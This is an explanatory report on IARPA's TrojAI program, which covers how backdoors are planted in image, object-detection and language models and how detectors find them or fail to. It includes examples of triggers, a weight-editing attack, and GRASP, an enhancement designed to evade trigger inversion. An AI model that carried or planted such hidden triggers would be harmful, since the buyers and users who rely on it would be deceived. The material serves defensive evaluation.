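# IARPA's TrojAI program and trojan detection as an acceptance test for procured AI models

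## What a trojaned model is and how TrojAI tested detectors

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour hidden in a trained AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, gives an example on its *TrojAI* program page. A model sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker who has tampered with the model can make it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. It still sorts everyone else correctly, so its users have no reason to suspect it.

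TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was IARPA's attempt to find trojaned models before anyone uses them. Research teams wrote software that inspects a finished model and estimates how likely it is to contain a trojan. A separate group of evaluators tested that software on thousands of models, about half of which they had trojaned. The results bear on whether agencies that buy AI from outside could use such a scan as an acceptance test, which a delivered product must pass before the buyer accepts it.

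### How a trojan gets in, and why accuracy testing misses it

Most of TrojAI's trojans came from data poisoning, which means planting a trojan by altering some of the examples a model learns from. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives the standard example, a model that learns to tell traffic signs apart. An attacker adds a few pictures to its training data that show stop signs with a yellow square on them, labeled "speed limit sign". The model learns to recognize ordinary signs, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Someone could then cause a self-driving car that uses the model to drive through a real stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

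An attacker can also plant a trojan by altering the training images while leaving every label correct, or by editing the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a weight-editing method that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its success rate was often close to 100% on language models of up to 6 billion parameters.

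An attacker wants a trojaned model to have high clean accuracy, which is how well it does its ordinary task on inputs without a trigger, and a high attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the trojan behaviour. TrojAI's models usually had both. The image classifiers in the first full test had a clean accuracy above 99%, according to *image-classification-jun2020*, the documentation that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published with them. Kristopher Reese, the IARPA program manager, estimated attack success rates of 90% to 95% for some of the program's models in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

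A buyer usually checks a model by running it on fresh examples and counting the errors. This measures clean accuracy but is unlikely to reveal a trojan, because a competent attacker picks a trigger that rarely appears in test data or everyday use. If five of 10,000 test photographs happened to include the patch and the trojan worked on all five, measured accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

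Trying possible triggers one by one is not much more effective, because there are too many combinations of shape, colour, size and position. The U.S. Army Research Office ruled out such brute-force searches from the start. Many of TrojAI's triggers also worked only on one class of object, only at a certain place in the picture or only in a certain colour. Reese and colleagues explain that, to limit a trigger to one class, the evaluators also put it on objects of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model learned to ignore it there. A tester who put the yellow square on a yield sign would therefore see the model identify the sign correctly.

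Models also make mistakes that no attacker planned, which complicates detection. A network that keeps confusing two classes may contain a trojan or may just be poorly trained. It may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone crafts after training to fool an untampered model. A detector that reacts to such flaws produces false alarms by flagging clean models. (The opposite error, passing a trojaned model, is a miss.) The evaluators tried to reduce false alarms by requiring high accuracy from their models and hardening them against adversarial examples. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told participants that the program was moving straight on from its second round partly because of concerns over false alarms. The third-round models had the same design as before, plus two kinds of training against adversarial examples.

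### The buyer's position

TrojAI assumed a buyer who had no part in making the model. A third party trains it, and then, as Reese and colleagues put it, "procurement needs to validate the received model". The buyer has the complete product, including the network's design, weights and source code, and can run it on any data. The U.S. Army Research Office meant this to match the access of a customer who has commissioned or purchased an AI. The buyer does not have the training data or any record of how training went, and has at most a small set of clean examples of the input the model is meant to handle.

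The Army Research Office had several reasons for starting from this point rather than trying to secure the training process. Data sets had grown to about a billion items, many of them crowdsourced, and no one can clean or monitor that many. Developers often adapt public models for new purposes, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. Vendors and model repositories may be malicious, compromised or incompetent, and someone may alter a model on a vendor's server or in transit to the user.

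The program excluded several checks that a real buyer might well want. Detectors could not use training data or training logs, and they could not compare the model with a trusted original. They had to work without knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan, and no human could inspect the model and make the final decision. Reese and colleagues also left out trojans that sit in the network's architecture instead of its weights, reasoning that a buyer can compare the design with well-known published ones and ask the vendor to justify any difference. TrojAI's scores therefore measure what an automatic scan can do on its own. They apply only where the buyer gets the weights, not where a customer can reach the model only through a vendor's online interface.

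In correspondence with SIGNAL Media, Reese hoped that some organisation would become "a sort of 'Underwriters Lab' for AI models", a reference to the American company that certifies the safety of electrical goods. The government could then assess models that industry offers it before acquiring them.

### The program and its participants

IARPA presented TrojAI to prospective teams at a proposers' day on 26 February 2019. It issued the solicitation on 2 May with the Army Research Office as partner, and full proposals were due on 25 July. Work began in 2020. IARPA planned to fund the program for two years, paying for eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year.

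In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of model and to repair, meaning removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. The field had changed a good deal since the solicitation came out, when GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a new and impressive language model. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The program's last data set dates from December 2024, and its final report from 23 January 2026.

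The evaluators were NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories. They built the models and analysed the results, and NIST ran the test machines. The research teams under contract, which IARPA calls performers, were to build the detectors. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International led these teams. University groups did much of the work, including groups from Purdue, Indiana University Bloomington, the University of California San Diego, Boston University and Stony Brook. Outsiders could also enter detectors, though Reese and colleagues concede that they had hoped for more engagement from the wider research community.

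### How a round worked

A round was one TrojAI test with its own set of clean and trojaned models. The evaluators first chose a task and the features to vary. In the image-classification round of June 2020 (Round 1), the task was to sort invented traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, into five classes. NIST trained three standard network designs on it. The triggers were single-coloured polygons with three to twelve sides, covering about 6% or 20% of the sign, and the poisoned pictures made up about 10% or 50% of the target class. The evaluators wanted to learn which of these choices made a trojan harder to find, but the detectors' scores were not strongly related to network design, trigger size or the share of poisoned pictures.

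The evaluators next divided the models into three groups. They published the training set, which had 1,000 models in this first round, and labeled each model as clean or trojaned. Teams used these models of known status, called reference models, to develop and calibrate their detectors. The test set and the holdout set had 100 models each, and both stayed on NIST's machines. NIST later found that a software bug had caused four models in the training set and two in the test set to be labeled as trojaned even though they contained no trigger. A detector that correctly judged those two test models to be clean would have been marked wrong, which could shift its score slightly.

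A team then packed its detector into a container, a single file holding the program and everything it needs to run, and sent it to NIST, where a server ran it in a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector had to examine one model at a time and return the probability that the model was trojaned. If it gave no answer for a model, perhaps because time had run out, NIST entered 0.5. The time limit was at first 24 hours for all 100 models, or about 14 minutes each. In the third round it was 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes each.

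TrojAI's test was sequestered, meaning that the evaluator ran each detector on models its developers never saw. This caused the teams some trouble, since research code tends to need help from the person who wrote it. But if the test models had been sent to the teams, they could have intervened by hand to help their software or studied the models for hints about the triggers.

Results went onto a public leaderboard, and teams could resubmit, eventually about every 12 hours. A known weakness of repeated submission is that a team can use changes in its score to tune its detector to the particular test models without seeing them. To catch this, the evaluators separately ran detectors on the holdout set, where a tuned detector would do worse. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, also warns that scores apply only to the data set in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan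 detection algorithm quality".

The evaluators produced 19,264 models for these tests over the whole program, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Another 28,235 models were left over because they were either not accurate enough or surplus. The table sums the counts that Reese and colleagues give for each data set.

| Kind of model | Data sets | Models | Public training models per data set |
|---|---|---|---|
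| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 | 287 to 1,104 |
| Text classifiers and other smaller language models | 6 | 6,882 | 48 to 1,656 |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware classifiers | 6 | 2,568 | 48 to 384 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward | 4 | 1,912 | 48 to 238 |
| Object detectors, which locate things in a picture | 2 | 918 | 121 to 144 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 2 to 12 |
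| All | 27 | 19,264 | |

Large language models, the kind agencies are now most likely to be offered, make up 1% of the total. TrojAI provides the most evidence on small image and text models of the early 2020s, with less as models get bigger and little on the largest.

The last column partly reflects cost, but also a deliberate policy of shrinking the public training sets over time. In some later rounds, a team received only one clean model and one trojaned one. The evaluators wanted detectors that would work on new models with little calibration, because an agency that has ordered one model will rarely own a thousand others of the same design, half of them with known trojans. The decline was uneven, and one network-traffic data set from March 2024 still came with 384 public models.

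The U.S. Army Research Office had also planned to make the tests more realistic by sketching stages in which only 2% of the models would be trojaned, or one for every 49 clean models. This step is harder to find in the totals, because roughly half of all the models the evaluators built were trojaned.

### Two ways to look for a trojan

Most detectors in the program belonged to one of two families. The first, weight analysis, computes statistics from a model's parameters, such as their average or largest values, and looks for patterns that separate trojaned models from clean ones. It is fast because it doesn't run the model, but it usually needs reference models to compare against and is less reliable on large networks.

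In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a change to the input that reliably makes the model give a particular wrong answer, and treats such a change as a likely trigger. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach" in the program's rounds, especially as models grew.

### How the program scored detectors

The first official score was cross-entropy, which penalizes confident errors heavily. If *p* is the detector's probability that a model is trojaned, the penalty is −ln(*p*) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. Cross-entropy is the average penalty over all models. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and there is no upper limit. A detector that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.693.

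The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) later replaced it as the score. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 means the detector scores every trojaned model above every clean one. An invented example with five models and two detectors shows how far the two measures can differ.

| Model | Truth | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
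|---|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | trojaned | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| C | clean | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| D | clean | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | clean | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| AUC | | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Detector 1's five penalties are 0.11, 0.51, 1.20, 0.22 and 0.11, which average 0.43. Its AUC is the fraction of pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which it scores the trojaned model higher. It does so in five of the six pairs, all except B against C, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Detector 2 ranks all six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Its cross-entropy is still worse than Detector 1's because it gives low probabilities to trojaned models.

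One confident mistake can make a cross-entropy score much worse. If Detector 1 had given the clean model C a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.70, the penalty for that answer would have been 4.61 and the average would have risen to 1.11, which is worse than answering 0.5 for every model.

The U.S. Army Research Office originally asked performers to halve the cross-entropy of random guessing at each stage. With equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, the target was 0.347, half of 0.693. For the planned stages with 2% trojaned models, it was 0.049, half of 0.098. Guessing scores better in those stages because a detector that always gives a 0.02 probability of a trojan is seldom far wrong.

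Teams reached the target in Round 1 within months. In August 2020 the evaluators ran the entries that had met it on the test set against the holdout models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the results. The best entry, from the team IceTorch, had a cross-entropy of 0.225 and an AUC of 0.971. The team Perspecta also passed, with a cross-entropy of 0.281 and an AUC of 0.920. Two others missed the target on the new models, with cross-entropies of 0.399 and 0.414, although both had an AUC of about 0.895. With only 100 models, the division between passing and failing was uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the cross-entropy of 0.399 includes the target.

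Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right if any answer of 0.5 or more counted as "trojaned", but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities to improve their cross-entropy scores. They also learned to clip them, for instance by never answering above 0.95, to limit the penalty for any single error. None of this made a detector better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. The evaluators came to think that cross-entropy rewarded the wrong work, so the program made AUC its main measure for detection.

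AUC does not indicate where a buyer should set the threshold, the score above which a model is rejected. Detector 2 in the example has a perfect AUC, and a threshold of 0.22 would classify all five models correctly. But a buyer who set the threshold at 0.5 would accept both trojaned models.

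## Image classifiers and object detectors

TrojAI began with image classifiers, partly because researchers had already used them heavily to study adversarial examples. It is also easy to search for images that cause a chosen error. A pixel's brightness can change by any small amount, so software can calculate how each change would affect the model's output and use the results to build such an image. Trigger inversion depends on this calculation, which is harder for text because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

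### How the triggers became harder to find

The image-classification rounds all used synthetic street scenes like those of June 2020. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes a second round much more varied than the first. Its models sorted signs into five to 25 classes and used more than 20 network designs instead of three, so a team could no longer tailor its detector to a few designs. Triggers took up 2% to 25% of the image, and poisoned images made up 1% to 50% of the target class.

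The August round also introduced colour filters as triggers. The attacker tints the whole picture, for example in sepia, instead of adding a patch. Reese and colleagues explain that many detectors looked for a compact patch that changes the model's answer, and a filter has no location to find. The evaluators also varied whether a trigger affected one class, two classes or all of them. A patch that works on every sign is easier to find than one that works only on stop signs, because the search can use any picture. The stop-sign patch will fail on most of the pictures if the search mixes stop signs with everything else.

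In December 2020 (Round 3), the evaluators kept the same triggers but trained the models to resist adversarial examples, mainly to reduce false alarms. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* gives the settings. One method, projected gradient descent, alters a training image in 2 to 16 small steps that each increase the model's error. The model then learns from the altered image with its correct label. A faster method, "Fast is Better than Free", needs only one step. NIST applied these methods to 10% or 30% of the batches of training images, at strengths of 4, 8 or 16 out of 255 brightness levels.

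Round 4, whose data set dates from February 2021, again made triggers harder to find. TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, told participants to expect subtler triggers, more than one in the same model, and conditions on when they would work. These conditions could include a trigger's colour or its place on the sign. For example, a red polygon could change the predicted class from 2 to 3, while a blue one changed it from 2 to 4. A search therefore had to find the right combination of shape, colour and position, and a near miss might have no effect.

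The program then ran no image-classification rounds for a year and a half. In *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, Majurski (2022) presented the next one as a way to capture the teams' progress since Round 4. Its models could contain up to four triggers. Reese and colleagues describe four as a practical limit because more triggers risk more ordinary classification errors, and with them more false alarms. The network designs now included a vision transformer, a newer type that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence.

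### How trigger inversion works

Many later scanners build on Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of other classes to that class.

Two sets of numbers describe the patch. The mask *m* has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the patch covers that pixel. The pattern Δ gives the patch's colour there. Stamping the patch on a clean picture *x* produces a new picture *x′*:

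*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. TrojAI's classifiers took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, so the mask has 50,176 numbers and the pattern has 150,528. Neural Cleanse chooses all of them to minimize this quantity over a set of clean pictures:

average of ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ · |*m*|

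Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the stamped picture. The loss ℓ is low when the model confidently assigns the picture to *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the patch's area in pixels, and λ sets how heavily that area counts. Without this penalty, the search could cover every picture with an image of a speed limit sign, which would get that answer from any competent model. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch shrinks but still changes the answer on more than 99% of the pictures.

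Neural Cleanse adjusts the mask and pattern much as ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, which here stay fixed. It computes how the total would change with each number in the mask and pattern, moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats.

Such a search will usually find a patch for every class, even in a clean model, because a large enough patch can make any sign look like any other. A patch much smaller than the rest indicates a trojan, so Neural Cleanse compares each patch's size with the median.

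Suppose a model with five classes gives masks of 1,900, 2,000, 2,100, 2,400 and 250 pixels. The median is 2,000, and the distances from it are 100, 0, 100, 400 and 1,750. The median of those distances is 100. Neural Cleanse multiplies that median by 1.4826 to get 148, which is comparable to a standard deviation when data follow a bell curve. It then divides each mask's distance by 148 to get an "anomaly index". The 250-pixel mask has an index of 11.8. Anything above 2 counts as an outlier, so the scan reports a trojan that targets that class. The 2,400-pixel mask has an index of 2.7, but the test ignores unusually large masks.

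This test needs a reasonable number of classes. With only two, both masks are equally far from the median, so both always have an index of 0.67. Neural Cleanse in this form could never flag the model in IARPA's example, which separates soldiers from civilians, however small the patch.

Filters cause a different problem. The formula can imitate a tint by setting the mask to a value such as 0.3 at every pixel, but the mask's values then add up to about 15,000, so the tint resembles a very large patch instead of a suspiciously small one. Clean models can also have small patches that act as triggers by accident, and Purdue's team tried to screen these out with a tool called Ex-Ray.

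### Faster searches and better candidates

Finding a trigger that works on only one class takes many more searches than finding one that works on all classes. For a model with *N* classes, *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) gives *N* searches for triggers that work on all classes and *N* × (*N* − 1) for triggers that turn one particular class into another. With 25 classes, that is 25 searches and 600. Under Round 3's limit of seven and a half minutes per model, a scanner would have had three-quarters of a second for each of the 600.

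K-Arm, the Purdue team's solution, is named after a classic problem in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines, or "arms", to keep playing. The scanner treats each search for a trigger patch as an arm. It tries them all briefly and then continues with one at a time, and each turn either produces a smaller patch or fails. It favours arms whose patches are already small or are shrinking quickly, because a planted trigger is generally easier to refine than an accidental one. The choice is partly random, so the scanner can return to arms it has neglected. The scan ends when a patch is small enough or time runs out.

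Reese and colleagues show why it matters how fast a patch shrinks. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's target class had the smallest patch after the first turn, so almost any rule would have chosen it. In another, the target's patch was larger than many others until the fifth turn, but K-Arm still found it because its rule considers the rate of shrinking. K-Arm's developers compared it with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, a scanner that looks for individual neurons able to switch the model's answer. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% and was slightly more accurate.

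A search for trigger patches that penalizes only size can return scattered pixels that fool the model but look nothing like a sticker. SRI's TopoTrigger also penalizes disconnected pieces. It identifies them with persistent homology, a mathematical technique that tracks which parts of a shape stay separate as the cut-off for counting a pixel as covered changes. TopoTrigger then repeats the search with a penalty for resembling earlier results, which produces a range of candidates that is more likely to include the real trigger when the target class is unknown.

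TopoTrigger then passes the candidates' shape, colour and success at changing answers to a small neural network, trained on reference models, that estimates whether the model under test is trojaned. The network's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models, so the method is less attractive to a buyer who has only a few.

The connectedness and size penalties both favour patches. Purdue's team developed UNICORN to recover other kinds of trigger by searching for a transformation of the whole input along with the mask and pattern. In the team's tests on two standard academic image datasets, the recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of inputs on average.

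Attackers can try to build trojans that resist trigger inversion. In most trojaned models, an input close to the real trigger also has some effect, which guides the search gradually towards the trigger. Performers on the program developed GRASP, an attack enhancement that removes much of this guidance while keeping the trojan working. In their experiments, it evaded gradient-based inversion. NIST's descriptions of the 2020 image rounds list no trojans of this kind, so the scores from those rounds measure how well detectors find trojans that were not designed to resist inversion.

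### Scores on image classifiers

The table gives the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for each round.

| Round | Main change | AUC | Cross-entropy | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 (1) | polygons, five classes | 0.91 | 0.30 | Purdue |
| August 2020 (2) | filters, more classes and designs | 0.91 | 0.34 | Purdue |
| December 2020 (3) | adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.32 | Purdue |
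| February 2021 (4) | multiple and conditional triggers | 0.93 | 0.34 | SRI |
| September 2022 (11) | up to four triggers, vision transformer | 0.86 | 0.48 | SRI |

The figures for the first four rounds are almost level, although the triggers became more complicated. All four entries met the original cross-entropy target of 0.347. This suggests that the teams improved about as fast as the test got harder. They also had around 1,000 reference models to practise on in each round. IceTorch's AUC on the Round 1 holdout models was higher than any of the four entries' figures.

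Trigger inversion worked better for some teams than for others. Indiana University Bloomington's entries had AUCs of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61 in the second, third and fourth rounds. Its second-round entry had a cross-entropy of 6.19, which a detector can only reach by assigning probabilities near 1 to wrong answers.

Weight analysis overtook inversion in September 2022. A linear classifier that used only the models' weights reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the best competing entry, and a cross-entropy of 0.10. One likely reason is that the evaluators had changed how they made their models. In the early rounds they trained each network from scratch, starting from different random weights, so even two clean networks had little in common. Later they inserted trojans into pretrained networks. Reese and colleagues say that this changed the weights very little, which made detection easier,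 especially for weight analysis.

The evaluators also tried to identify which properties of a model made a trojan hard to find. They trained decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a model's properties whether the better entries in each round would classify it correctly. The results differ so much between rounds that general rules are hard to draw from them.

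Less accurate trojaned models were harder to judge in Round 4, but more accurate ones were harder in Round 11. Purdue's Round 4 detectors were about eight percentage points less accurate on models with a single trigger, while in Round 11 the number of triggers made less than two points of difference. The final report is inconsistent about how the share of poisoned pictures affected detection in Round 4. Its analysis finds that a larger share made detection harder, but its summary of the round lists a smaller share as the difficulty.

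The evaluators had introduced filter triggers to defeat searches for compact patches, but in Round 11, detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned models without any filter trigger than on those with one. Reese and colleagues suggest that altering a whole image may be a poor way to escape detection, because a small local change is subtler. The result also depends on the detectors, since the strong weight-based entries in this round did not need to search for a trigger.

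In the same round, detectors gave the right answer for 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. For some teams, accuracy also varied with the network design. One set of entries from Indiana University Bloomington was right for 95% of ResNet50 models but only 67% of those using MobileNet v2, a small design meant for phones. A buyer considering a MobileNet would not see this difference in an average over the round.

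Reese and colleagues trust the Round 11 analysis more because its models were better balanced across the properties under study. They also wanted to run the older detectors on the new models to see how much of the change came from better detection software, but the old detectors could not load the new files because the PyTorch library had changed. Round 11 therefore did not directly measure how much progress the teams had made since Round 4.

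### Triggers that make an object disappear

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, and an attacker can interfere with any part of that list. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes four effects:

- A misclassification trigger changes a box's label.
- An evasion trigger deletes a box.
- A localization trigger moves a box up, down, left or right by its own size.
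- An injection trigger adds a box around the trigger itself.

The first three can be local, affecting only the object that carries the trigger, or global, affecting every object of that class in the picture. Reese and colleagues illustrate a local deletion with a photograph of several zebras in which the model detects every zebra except the one with the patch.

Deletion is the most worrying of these effects for a system that watches for vehicles or people, because an analyst may never have a reason to check an image in which the system detects nothing. If a trigger instead makes the system label a truck as a bus, the system still reports an object, and an analyst who looks at the image may notice the mistake. A global deletion trigger is worse, since a single patch in the background could hide a whole column of trucks.

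The triggers in these rounds also had to look less artificial. The evaluators gave some polygons a texture, and in one example they put the trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could pass for public art. In the February 2023 round, whether a trigger worked could depend on its texture or shape, as well as its colour or position. The evaluators also put inactive triggers into clean models, so a detector could not treat every sensitivity to a patch as evidence of a trojan.

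### How ODSCAN narrows the search

Trigger inversion takes much more computation on an object detector than on an image classifier. The photographs in the August 2022 round came from COCO, a public collection with 80 object classes, which makes 6,320 possible pairs of a true class and a false one. For each pair, the scanner must also choose where to put the patch and which boxes to try to change. A detector evaluates far more boxes than it reports. The standard version of SSD, one of the designs in the later round, starts with 8,732.

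The evaluators allowed ten minutes to scan each model. Purdue's team adapted existing scanners for image classifiers, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, and found that they took about 50 hours per model on average, 300 times the limit. At that rate, one machine would have needed 300 days to scan the round's 144 test models. A buyer with one important model could wait 50 hours, but the team's later tests showed that the adapted scanners were also inaccurate.

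The team's own scanner, ODSCAN, usually finishes in a few hundred seconds. It first runs the model on a few clean images to choose the class pairs most likely to be part of an attack. For each pair, it puts a trial patch on or near an object of the first class and tries to change all the candidate boxes to the second class at once.

After a few steps, it keeps only the boxes whose confidence in the false class has become unusually high, and it repeats this selection during the search. The shortcut works because a patch mostly affects nearby boxes and neighbouring boxes tend to respond together.

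ODSCAN's design assumes that most attacks on object detectors use patches, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real vehicle but can hardly apply a colour filter to a whole street. It also restricts the patch to a polygon, defined by a mathematical function that lets the search adjust the corners gradually. This restriction keeps the search from spreading faint changes across the whole picture and helps it find triggers that work only in a precise form, which a looser search might miss.

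The last step is to decide whether the recovered patch is a trojan's trigger or merely exploits a weakness that the model acquired by accident. This is difficult because patches can succeed more than half the time on untampered models, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore uses both the number of images the patch affects and the model's confidence in the changed boxes.

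In its developers' tests, ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models, against 0.61 for six adapted scanners. The two rounds had 594 public training models and test models combined, so the accuracy figure appears to include many models that the developers could study. The leaderboard scores are better evidence. ODSCAN came second in August 2022 with an AUC of 0.951, behind a customized version from the same group, and first in February 2023 with 0.926.

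### Why one method collapsed and the other did not

The linear classifier that did so well on image classifiers also did well on the first set of object detectors, but six months later its performance was close to chance.

| | August 2022 (Round 10) | February 2023 (Round 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO photographs | synthetic traffic-sign scenes and aerial photographs |
| Network designs | 2 | 3 |
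| Public training models | 144 | 121 |
| Linear classifier, AUC | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Linear classifier, cross-entropy | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| ODSCAN, AUC | 0.951 | 0.926 |

A cross-entropy of 1.14 is worse than guessing. Six other configurations of the classifier had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56, so poor tuning does not explain the result. An SRI method that examined how a model's weights would need to change in response to trial triggers also did poorly here, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.90 in the September 2022 image round. SRI scored 0.76 when it instead counted how often trial triggers changed an object's predicted class.

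NIST designed the later round partly to test how well trojan detectors work on models trained with different kinds of image. Some models learned to find invented traffic signs in front of backgrounds from real streets or the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Others learned from DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs with hand-labeled objects such as ships, planes and vehicles. The linear classifier learns from reference models which weights tend to differ between clean and trojaned models, and it can do so only if the models are otherwise alike.

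The models in the August 2022 round shared one collection of photographs and used two designs, with about 72 public models for each design. The February 2023 round had about 40 for each design, only half of them trojaned, spread across several data sets and four trigger effects. Reese and colleagues say that the earlier round favoured detectors that learn from reference models.

The amount of training probably mattered as well. The standard versions of these networks are already trained on COCO, so further training on COCO should barely change them, and a trojan would account for much of that change. A network that has to learn about traffic signs or aerial photographs changes a great deal even without a trojan. The evaluators' figures fit this explanation. In August 2022, almost half of the detector judgements they analysed concerned models trained for fewer than four passes over the data,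 and 94% of those were correct, compared with 75% of the rest. In February 2023, nearly a fifth concerned models trained for 51 passes or more.

The later round changed the images, the designs and the spare capacity in the networks at the same time. No experiment separated their effects, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the fall.

ODSCAN avoided most of the problem because it does not depend on models resembling one another. It runs each model and checks whether a small patch can control it, a test that applies equally to models that detect traffic signs and models that detect ships. The evaluators found that Purdue's entries were largely unaffected by the network design or the source of the images. SRI's and ICSI's weaker entries were sensitive to the background images.

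A buyer who has commissioned a single model for a specialized task is closer to the situation in February 2023 than to that in August 2022, and probably worse off, since there may be no similar models to learn from. The linear classifier's 0.96 is therefore of very little use to that buyer, though ODSCAN's 0.926 is at least relevant.

Even ODSCAN's result may not carry over to other attacks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces DistScan, a scanner that examines the boxes a model predicts before it discards duplicates. In tests on what the paper calls scene-level attacks, ODSCAN classified 50% of the models correctly in every configuration, no better than chance, while DistScan averaged about 96%.

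The same paper also tested both detectors on 360 more models in 18 settings, with attacks that made objects appear, change class or vanish, much like TrojAI's own. ODSCAN's average AUC was 0.58, against 0.87 for DistScan. This result is harder to discount than the earlier comparison, which can be discounted because ODSCAN looks for patches around individual objects and its developers never claimed to cover attacks on a whole scene.

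DistScan's developers ran both scanners themselves and had more reason to tune their own carefully. TrojAI's score came from a sequestered test in which every team tuned its own software. But a buyer would also be running someone else's scanner on unfamiliar models. The drop from 0.926 to 0.58 is large enough that the buyer would need to retest ODSCAN on models like the one on offer before relying on it.

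## Text classifiers

In March 2021 TrojAI moved on to language models that each do one job. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative. Named-entity recognizers label the words that refer to people, places and other named things. Question-answering models pick out the part of a passage that answers a question. Most of these models combined a pretrained language network, such as Google's BERT from 2018, with a small classifier that made the final decision.

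### Words and phrases as triggers

An attacker sets off a trojan in one of these models by inserting text into the input. TrojAI's triggers were single characters, single words or short phrases. Some phrases had no real meaning, such as "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and others were common idioms.

Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two kinds of phrase. Ordinary users will almost never type the odd combination by accident, but anyone who reads the text is likely to notice it. An idiom passes unnoticed, but people also use it innocently and set off the trojan, so a buyer who tests the model on enough ordinary reviews might find the fault.

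As with images, the evaluators made some triggers conditional, so that they worked only on one class of text or only in the second half of the input. The program did not try triggers that affect a whole text, such as a writing style, the way a colour filter affects a whole image.

### Why inversion is harder for text

Trigger inversion cannot change text gradually, as it does an image. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses each token's number to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. BERT has 30,522 tokens and 768 numbers in each embedding. Its token for "way" is number 2,126, and there is no token 2,126.1 to try next. Testing every phrase is also impractical, because even 7,000 common words make 343 billion three-word phrases.

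A search can skip the lookup and adjust the embedding directly, because the model's output changes smoothly with the embedding. But the resulting embedding may not correspond to any word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives the example of a TrojAI sentiment model whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them.

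For example, suppose a model has a four-word vocabulary and each word's embedding is a single number: 2 for "actor", 3 for "candle", 4 for "sunset" and 8 for "plot". The trigger is "candle", and any inserted embedding between 2.75 and 3.25 activates the trojan. If the search can blend words, it may settle on an equal mix of "actor" and "sunset", which averages 3. The model then responds as it would to "candle", but neither "actor" nor "sunset" activates the trojan, and the mix can't be entered as text.

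### PICCOLO: find some of the words, then test the model's reaction

PICCOLO, a scanner from Purdue and Rutgers, uses blends of word embeddings during its search but not as the final result. It inserts an unknown word into a few clean sentences and represents that word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in a 7,000-word vocabulary. The unknown word's embedding is the average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. This replaces the embedding lookup with multiplication and addition, so the search can adjust the probabilities gradually.

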